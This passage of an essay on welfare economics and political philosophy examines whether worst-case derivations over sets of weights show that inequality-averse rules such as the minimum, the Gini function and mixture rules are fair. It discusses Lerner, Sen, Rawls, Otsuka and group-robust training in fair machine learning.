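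The method evaluates policies ex ante, partly because ex post evaluation would be useless here for some rules. When there are fewer resources than people, every round leaves somebody with nothing, so the minimum and the geometric mean of the actual utilities are always zero.

How the planner uses her knowledge depends on her welfare function. Suppose there are two people and one resource per round, and the average benefits turn out to be 3 and 1. A utilitarian ends up giving every resource to the first person. A planner who uses the minimum gives the first person a chance of ¼ and the second a chance of ¾, so that each can expect 0.75. A planner who uses the geometric mean with equal weights does best by giving each person a chance of ½ whatever their benefits are, so she doesn't need to learn them.

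### Incomes known only within a band

Statistical offices often record incomes in bands, so a planner doesn't know the exact distribution. One way to measure inequality from such data is to compute the Gini coefficient twice, once with every income at the bottom of its band and once with every income at the top, and take a weighted average. Suppose three people's incomes lie between 1 and 3, 4 and 6, and 16 and 20. The coefficient is 0.48 at the bottom of the bands and 0.39 at the top, so the average with equal weights is 0.43.

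This avoids guessing how incomes are spread within a band, but it isn't a worst case. If the true incomes are 1, 4 and 20, the coefficient is 0.51, higher than both figures. The Gini welfare function, however, rises with every income, so its true value must lie between 3.67 and 5.89, its values at the two ends. Either way, the planner has chosen a Gini measure before considering what she doesn't know, so this kind of ignorance can't be the reason for her concern about inequality.

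### Supplying the missing facts

While Lerner's planner doesn't know which person has utility √x and which has 2√x, all four rules in the table lead her to give each person 50 units, whether she goes by the expected value or the worst case, because Sen's general result covers them all. Once she finds out, the rules lead to different divisions.

| Rule | Units for the person with √x | Units for the person with 2√x | Their utilities |
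|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 20 | 80 | 4.5 and 17.9 |
| Geometric mean | 50 | 50 | 7.1 and 14.1 |
| Gini function with weights ¾ and ¼ | 69 | 31 | 8.3 and 11.1 |
| Minimum | 80 | 20 | 8.9 and 8.9 |

The 80/20 division in the last row makes the two people equally well off, and it is the mistake the utilitarian was trying to avoid. The planner's earlier choice of equal shares is therefore no evidence of whether she cared about equality.

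Friedman used such a test against Lerner, borrowing the argument from Henry Simons. Suppose we discovered that a hundred Americans were such efficient "pleasure machines" that maximising total utility required giving each of them ten thousand times the income of the next most efficient person. Friedman doubted that Lerner would accept this, and concluded that equality was a more fundamental aim than maximising total utility.

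Sen's *Equality of What?* (1979) considers a disabled person who gets half as much utility from any income as somebody else does, which is the relation between √x and 2√x. A utilitarian gives the disabled person less money, so she is worse off both because of her disability and because of her lower income. Sen points out that this doesn't happen in every case of disability, since a utilitarian gives the disabled person more if extra money would do more for her than for the other person. He objects that utilitarians look only at how much good the next unit of income would do and ignore how well off each person already is. When everyone has the same utility function, a utilitarian recommends equality, which Sen calls "egalitarianism by serendipity". Lerner's theorem extends this accidental equality to people whose utility functions differ but whom the planner can't tell apart.

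A utilitarian might reply that nobody could ever supply these facts. Asking people doesn't help, since everyone would claim to be whichever type gets more. Gauthier and Laroque (2017) note that if people always want more income and a government can't observe how they value it, equal sharing is the only division it can carry out. Offering people lotteries sometimes reveals how quickly their utility levels off, but people with utility functions √x and 2√x would choose the same lotteries. Friedman answers that talk of capacities is meaningless unless we could at least conceivably measure them. A utilitarian who denies that we could can't say that total utility is higher under one division than another, which leaves no total to maximise in Lerner's theorem.

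She could also choose the utility scale so that a unit of income for the disabled person counts for more. Sen replies that utility would then represent moral importance instead of how people's lives are going. Few people would object to maximising the total of such numbers, but only because she would already have made the important moral decisions when choosing the scale.

The test is less clear for somebody who cares about equal resources rather than equal utilities. Tesfatsion contrasts the work that followed Lerner with a second approach, begun by Duncan Foley in 1967, in which a division is fair if nobody would prefer another person's share. When there is only money to divide and everyone wants more of it, equal shares are the only division without envy. Knowing people's utilities doesn't change this, so the disabled person gets 50 units, more than a utilitarian would give her but less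 than she needs to be as well off as the other person.

The test also applies to the developer choosing between the even and uneven models. Suppose the hospital tells her that the third group will make up 5 per cent of its patients and that this share won't change. The average error is then 6.25 per cent for the uneven model and 15.25 per cent for the even one. If she preferred the even model only because she didn't know the mix of patients, she will now switch, and the third group's error rate will rise from 20 to 30 per cent. But if she preferred it for the sake of the third group, she has no reason to switch. *Learning Across Heterogeneous Feature Spaces with Group Robustness* gives both reasons for using group DRO, so a hospital can't tell from the training method alone which reason its developer had.

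## Whether a worst-case derivation shows that a rule is fair

The hospital can't tell whether its developer protected the third group out of caution or for the group's own sake. One might answer that her reason doesn't matter as long as the rule she used is fair. The worst-case derivations suggest an argument that it is:

1. A rule is fair if people would choose it without knowing their own place in society.
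2. Some weight set W captures what they don't know.
3. A rational chooser guards against the worst case in W.
4. So the welfare function that W produces is fair.

This argument must be missing something, because it supports conflicting rules. One choice of W yields the average, which ranks A = (1, 4, 16) above B = (2, 5, 9), and another yields the minimum, which ranks B above A.

### Prudence and fairness

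Someone who picks B because she fears being the worst-off person in A is being prudent. Critics of the veil object that fear for oneself is different from concern for others.

Otsuka (2025), in *Reciprocity, Justifiability to Each, and the Difference Principle*, develops this objection with an example from the philosopher Thomas Nagel. A family with two children can move to the city or to a suburb. The healthy child would have a utility of 20 in the city and 25 in the suburb, while the disabled child would have 10 in the city and 6 in the suburb. The suburb has the higher total, but Otsuka thinks the family should choose the city, because the disabled child is worse off and so has the stronger claim. If the family instead had only one child, who was equally likely to turn out healthy or disabled, the child's expected utility would be 15 in the city and 15.5 in the suburb, and Otsuka would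 choose the suburb.

Behind a veil of ignorance, someone with an equal chance of being either of two children faces the same possible gains and losses, with the same chances, as a single child, so she has no reason to choose differently. Yet with two children, one bears the loss and the other enjoys the gain. Rawls (1968) makes a similar complaint about utilitarianism in *Distributive Justice*. A person may let her own later gains make up for her earlier losses, but justice does not allow us to reason this way when the gains and losses belong to different people.

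A more cautious chooser behind the veil does pick the city. Under the mixture rule, she picks it whenever the minimum has more than one ninth of the weight. But she would then pick the city for the single child too, since caution is her only reason. If the two cases call for different choices, no single attitude to risk will produce both. Weithman describes Buchak as equating a person's attitude to risk within her own life with the priority that some people should have over others. Buchak requires the attitude to be reasonable, which limits this priority, but the priority still comes from an attitude to risk.

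The same thing happens with money. Suppose a chooser has an equal chance of living with the utility function √x or 2√x. She maximises her expected utility by assigning 20 of 100 units to the first life and 80 to the second, as the informed utilitarian did. If the first life is that of Sen's disabled person, she has chosen the division Sen objected to. *The veil of ignorance violates priority* (2008) concludes that we should reject the veil as a tool for discovering what justice requires. This example counts only against a veil combined with expected utility, because a chooser who maximised the minimum utility would assign the 80 units to the disabled person.

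Contractualists hold that principles are just if free and equal people would agree to them under fair conditions. They can reply that the critics have confused the people in the thought experiment with the people who accept its result. Rawls, in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), calls the parties behind the veil mutually disinterested, meaning that they take no interest in one another's interests, but he denies that this makes them egoists who care only about things like wealth and prestige. Because no party knows her own circumstances, she can't design principles to suit them, and to look after herself she has to look after whoever she might turn out to be. Real citizens do know their places in society, so a rich citizen who accepts the principles can't be doing so for fear of turning out poor.

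This answers the charge about motives well, but it doesn't help with Nagel's example. Otsuka objects that the chooser can't take account of who gains and who loses, and that would be true whatever her motives were.

### Rawls's arguments without the veil

*Distributive Justice* also gives several arguments for Rawls's principle that do not use the veil. Rawls writes that they "may stand on their own", although he thinks they are stronger when the parties put them to one another.

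One of Rawls's arguments is that someone who objects when social class determines people's incomes should also object when talent does, because nobody deserves the class or talents they were born with. He would let talented people profit from their good fortune, rather than eliminate differences in talent, but on terms that also help those who were less lucky. He finds the same idea in fraternity, which he understands as not wanting greater advantages unless they benefit people who are less well off, as in an ideal family. He also argues that asking someone to accept less so that people who already have more can have still more treats her as a means to their welfare. Finally, he says that people tend to support institutions that are good for them, so a society in which everyone benefits from the inequalities will be more stable.

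None of this involves risk, and it supports the minimum better than it supports the rules between the minimum and the average. By the standard of fraternity, the third person in A shouldn't want 16 instead of 9 if this leaves the first person with 1 instead of 2. The mixture rule with γ = ½ still ranks A higher. As Otsuka reports, Rawls rejected such compromises because giving any weight to the gains of the more fortunate would favour them twice over.

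Rawls's argument from reciprocity is less convincing. Suppose society consists of two equally large groups, mechanics and analysts. If everyone had to have the same income, they would have $30,000 each, because nobody would have much reason to train or work hard. Under high taxes, mechanics have $50,000 and analysts $75,000. Under low taxes, they have $40,000 and $100,000. Rawls favours high taxes because low taxes would benefit the analysts at the mechanics' expense. But both systems are mutually beneficial compared with equality, because both groups have more. To single out high taxes, Rawls imagines society moving away from equality in small steps and stopping when a further step would make somebody worse off. Otsuka replies that society need not move through tax rates in sequence, and that we can just as well compare equality directly with low taxes.

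He thinks that someone with an equal chance of being anyone would choose low taxes, provided that $40,000 is enough to live on, because the average income would then be $70,000 instead of $62,500. But he keeps Rawls's principle and gives up the veil of ignorance. He asks instead how we could justify low taxes to a mechanic. Even under high taxes, analysts would have more than she does, and low taxes would make them richer and her poorer.

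This justification compares how the mechanic fares with how she would otherwise have fared. An anonymous welfare function can't make that comparison. Suppose the country could instead build its economy around manual skill, so that mechanics had $100,000 and analysts $40,000. The option with $50,000 for mechanics and $75,000 for analysts still has the higher minimum, but the mechanics, its worst-off group, would have twice as much under the alternative.

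Otsuka has a purer example. A hundred people stand on the hundred steps of an escalator, and each person's height on the escalator represents her level of well-being. We can leave them there, or move the lowest person to the top and everyone else down one step. Otsuka thinks we should move them, because one person gains 99 steps and everyone else loses only one. The average, the minimum, the Gini function and the power means all rank the two arrangements as equal, and so would anyone behind a veil of ignorance. A defender of anonymity can reply that the same reasoning would then tell us to move the new lowest person to the top, and that after a hundred such moves, each counted as an improvement, everyone would be back on her original step. So this reasoning can't rank societies, though it may still be the right way to choose between two options.

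### What the chooser doesn't know

A planner can guard against the worst case and still clearly favor one person. Suppose W contains every weight vector that gives the first person a weight of at least 0.9. The worst-case value is then 9.1 for (10, 1, 1) and 8 for (8, 8, 8), so the planner prefers (10, 1, 1), even though moving there from (8, 8, 8) takes seven units from each of two people to give the first person two. The planner's guarantee still holds for every weight vector in W, as any worst-case guarantee does.

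One could object that someone with at least a 90% chance of being the first person is hardly ignorant of her place. But then we are requiring her to be equally ignorant about every place, and we require this because we already think people should count equally.

Impartiality still doesn't determine the size of W. A chooser behind a veil that hides everything about her identity has no evidence that each person's weight is at least 1/6 rather than 1/8 or 0. If we chose the limit because we believe nobody should count for less than half of her fair share, W is based on a moral view, and calling it ignorance doesn't give us another reason to accept it.

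The shape of W matters too. In *Algorithms and Analysis for Optimizing Robust Objectives in Fair Machine Learning*, Cousins also considers planners who allow for all weight vectors within some distance of their best guess, which can be measured in several ways. The utility vectors (0, 6, 12) and (2, 2, 14) have the same average and the same gap between highest and lowest. If the adversary starts from equal weights and may shift up to a tenth of the total weight between people, both societies have a worst-case welfare of 4.8. If the adversary may instead choose any weights within a straight-line distance of 0.2 from equal weights, the first society's worst-case welfare is 4.30 and the second's is 4.04. It is hard to see how ignorance of one's place in society could alone justify using one distance rather than the other.

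Rawls openly built moral ideas into the choice. In *A Theory of Justice*, he describes the original position, his version of the choice behind the veil, as "characterized so as to lead to a certain conception of justice". In *Distributive Justice*, he accepts that Harsanyi had derived utilitarianism from a similar situation with a single chooser who takes risks, and remarks that such a result would be a disaster for the contract view. He prefers his own version, in which people choose together and bind themselves permanently, because he thinks it is closer to the conditions of human life and better expresses reasonable limits on the choice of first principles. *On Several Approaches to Equality of Opportunity* (Roemer 2012) recounts that Ronald Dworkin designed another choice, defining equality of resources by the insurance contracts people would make behind a thin veil.

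If several conditions are each plausible by themselves, together they can support a principle we would otherwise have doubted, even if the author chose them to reach that conclusion. But here the choice between the average, the minimum and the rules in between depends on W, and no agreed conditions determine W. Someone who already prefers the average will see no reason to accept a large W.

### Why guard against the worst?

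Suppose we agree on a set W of weight vectors that treats people alike. A planner who thinks no part of W is more likely than any other could average the vectors. This average gives everyone the same weight, however large W is, so she would be a utilitarian. Therefore, when payoffs are simply utilities and W is impartial, all of a worst-case planner's aversion to inequality comes from her caution.

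She could also consider the best case. If each of three people must have a weight of at least 0.1, the lowest and highest weighted averages are 2.8 and 13.3 for A, and 3 and 7.9 for B. A planner who looks only at the lowest picks B. If she gives the highest 4 per cent of the weight in her decision, she picks A, by 3.22 to 3.20.

If Gajdos and Kandil are right that rationality doesn't settle how much to dislike uncertainty, it would be harsh to call this planner irrational. Mongin and Pivato credit Prasanta Pattanaik with a related objection to Harsanyi's use of expected utility. Pattanaik argued in 1968 that the observer's attitude to risk is purely subjective, so observers with different attitudes will arrive at different welfare functions. A defender of the worst case can say, as Buchak does about risk, that we ought to be cautious when we choose for other people. This may well be true,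 but it is a moral principle and needs a moral defence.

Worst-case reasoning also gives W an oddly sharp boundary. If each weight must be at least 1/6, the planner evaluates A as if (2/3, 1/6, 1/6) were certain to be correct and ignores (0.68, 0.16, 0.16), though few people's doubts end so abruptly. A penalty for distorting the weights avoids the sharp boundary, but then she has to choose the size of the penalty. The boundary makes more sense as a moral limit on how little anyone may count, because such a limit can be sharp. But someone who defends it this way is no longer saying what a rational person would do in ignorance.

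### What a derivation can show

By Gilboa and Schmeidler's theorem, every ranking that satisfies their six axioms is a worst case over some W. The mixture rule with γ = ½ ranks A above B and the standard Gini function ranks B above A, yet each follows from some W. So does the rule of the planner who gives the first person nine tenths of the weight. The existence of a derivation therefore gives us no reason to prefer one of these rules to another.

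A worst-case derivation does distinguish these rules from some others. For example, no W yields the median. The median is 4 in both (0, 4, 4) and (4, 4, 0), but 2 in their equal mixture, (2, 4, 2). When two societies have the same worst-case value, a mixture of them never has a lower one. Someone who thinks this counts against the median can appeal directly to the axiom about mixtures, without an adversary.

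A welfare function W also doesn't always explain why a planner ranks societies as she does. If we found W by asking her how she ranks various societies, we can't then give W as her reason for those rankings.

Cousins suggests that a derivation may lend credence to a rule if its set of weight vectors, W, is natural. This requirement is sensible, and it favours the set of all weight vectors over one constructed to fit a favourite formula. But a set can be a natural description of uncertainty and still give a strange account of fairness, as the set behind the Gini function does when the weights are group sizes.

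Cousins doesn't claim that his derivations prove the rules fair. He regards the robustness of a rule and its fairness as closely connected but distinct. In his conclusion, he says that our reason for helping needy groups is a sense that we ought to, rather than any thought that we might end up in their position. When he discusses planners who don't know the true weights, he generally assumes they have already chosen a fair objective, and treats their uncertainty as a separate matter.

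He also describes a way to derive the minimum from fairness alone. It adds to the axioms for the Gini function the condition that a transfer from a better-off person to a worse-off one is beneficial however little of it arrives. "Beneficial" here can only mean that the transfer never makes things worse, since the minimum doesn't change when the second-worst-off person gains. Someone who finds the condition too extreme can at least see which moral claim she is rejecting.

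### The use of an imaginary opponent

The derivations are still useful to people who disagree about inequality. Suppose two officials can't agree whether A or B is better, but both accept a floor under everyone's weight. They can then narrow their disagreement to whether anyone may count for less than 1/8, the floor at which A and B tie. If the entries stand for groups and the officials disagree only because they have different estimates of the groups' sizes, a census could settle the matter. If they still disagree after the census, they know their disagreement is moral.

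Weight sets also let us compare the officials' views beyond this one case. An official who accepts a floor of 0.1 is at least as egalitarian, by Mongin and Pivato's definition, as one who insists on 1/6, because her W contains his. When neither set contains the other, the officials can still combine them by using every weight vector in either set, which gives each society the lower of their two values. Suppose one official uses the mixture rule with γ = ½, which values A at 4 and B at 3.67, and the other uses the standard Gini function, which values A at 3.67 and B at 3.78. The combined rule values both societies at 3.67, so it ranks them equally. It is at least as egalitarian as either official's own rule, so it is a cautious compromise that the less egalitarian official might not welcome.

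People can also support the same formula for different moral reasons. One supporter of the mixture rule with γ = ½ may believe that everyone must count for at least half of her fair share. Another may trust the veil of ignorance and take a position halfway between Harsanyi's neutrality and Rawls's pessimism. Mongin and Pivato note that both utilitarians and followers of Kant can use the idea of impartial choice. A tax authority could therefore adopt the mixture rule without first deciding which of its supporters is right. But if some of them supported the rule only because they lacked certain information, the authority would have to decide once that information became available.
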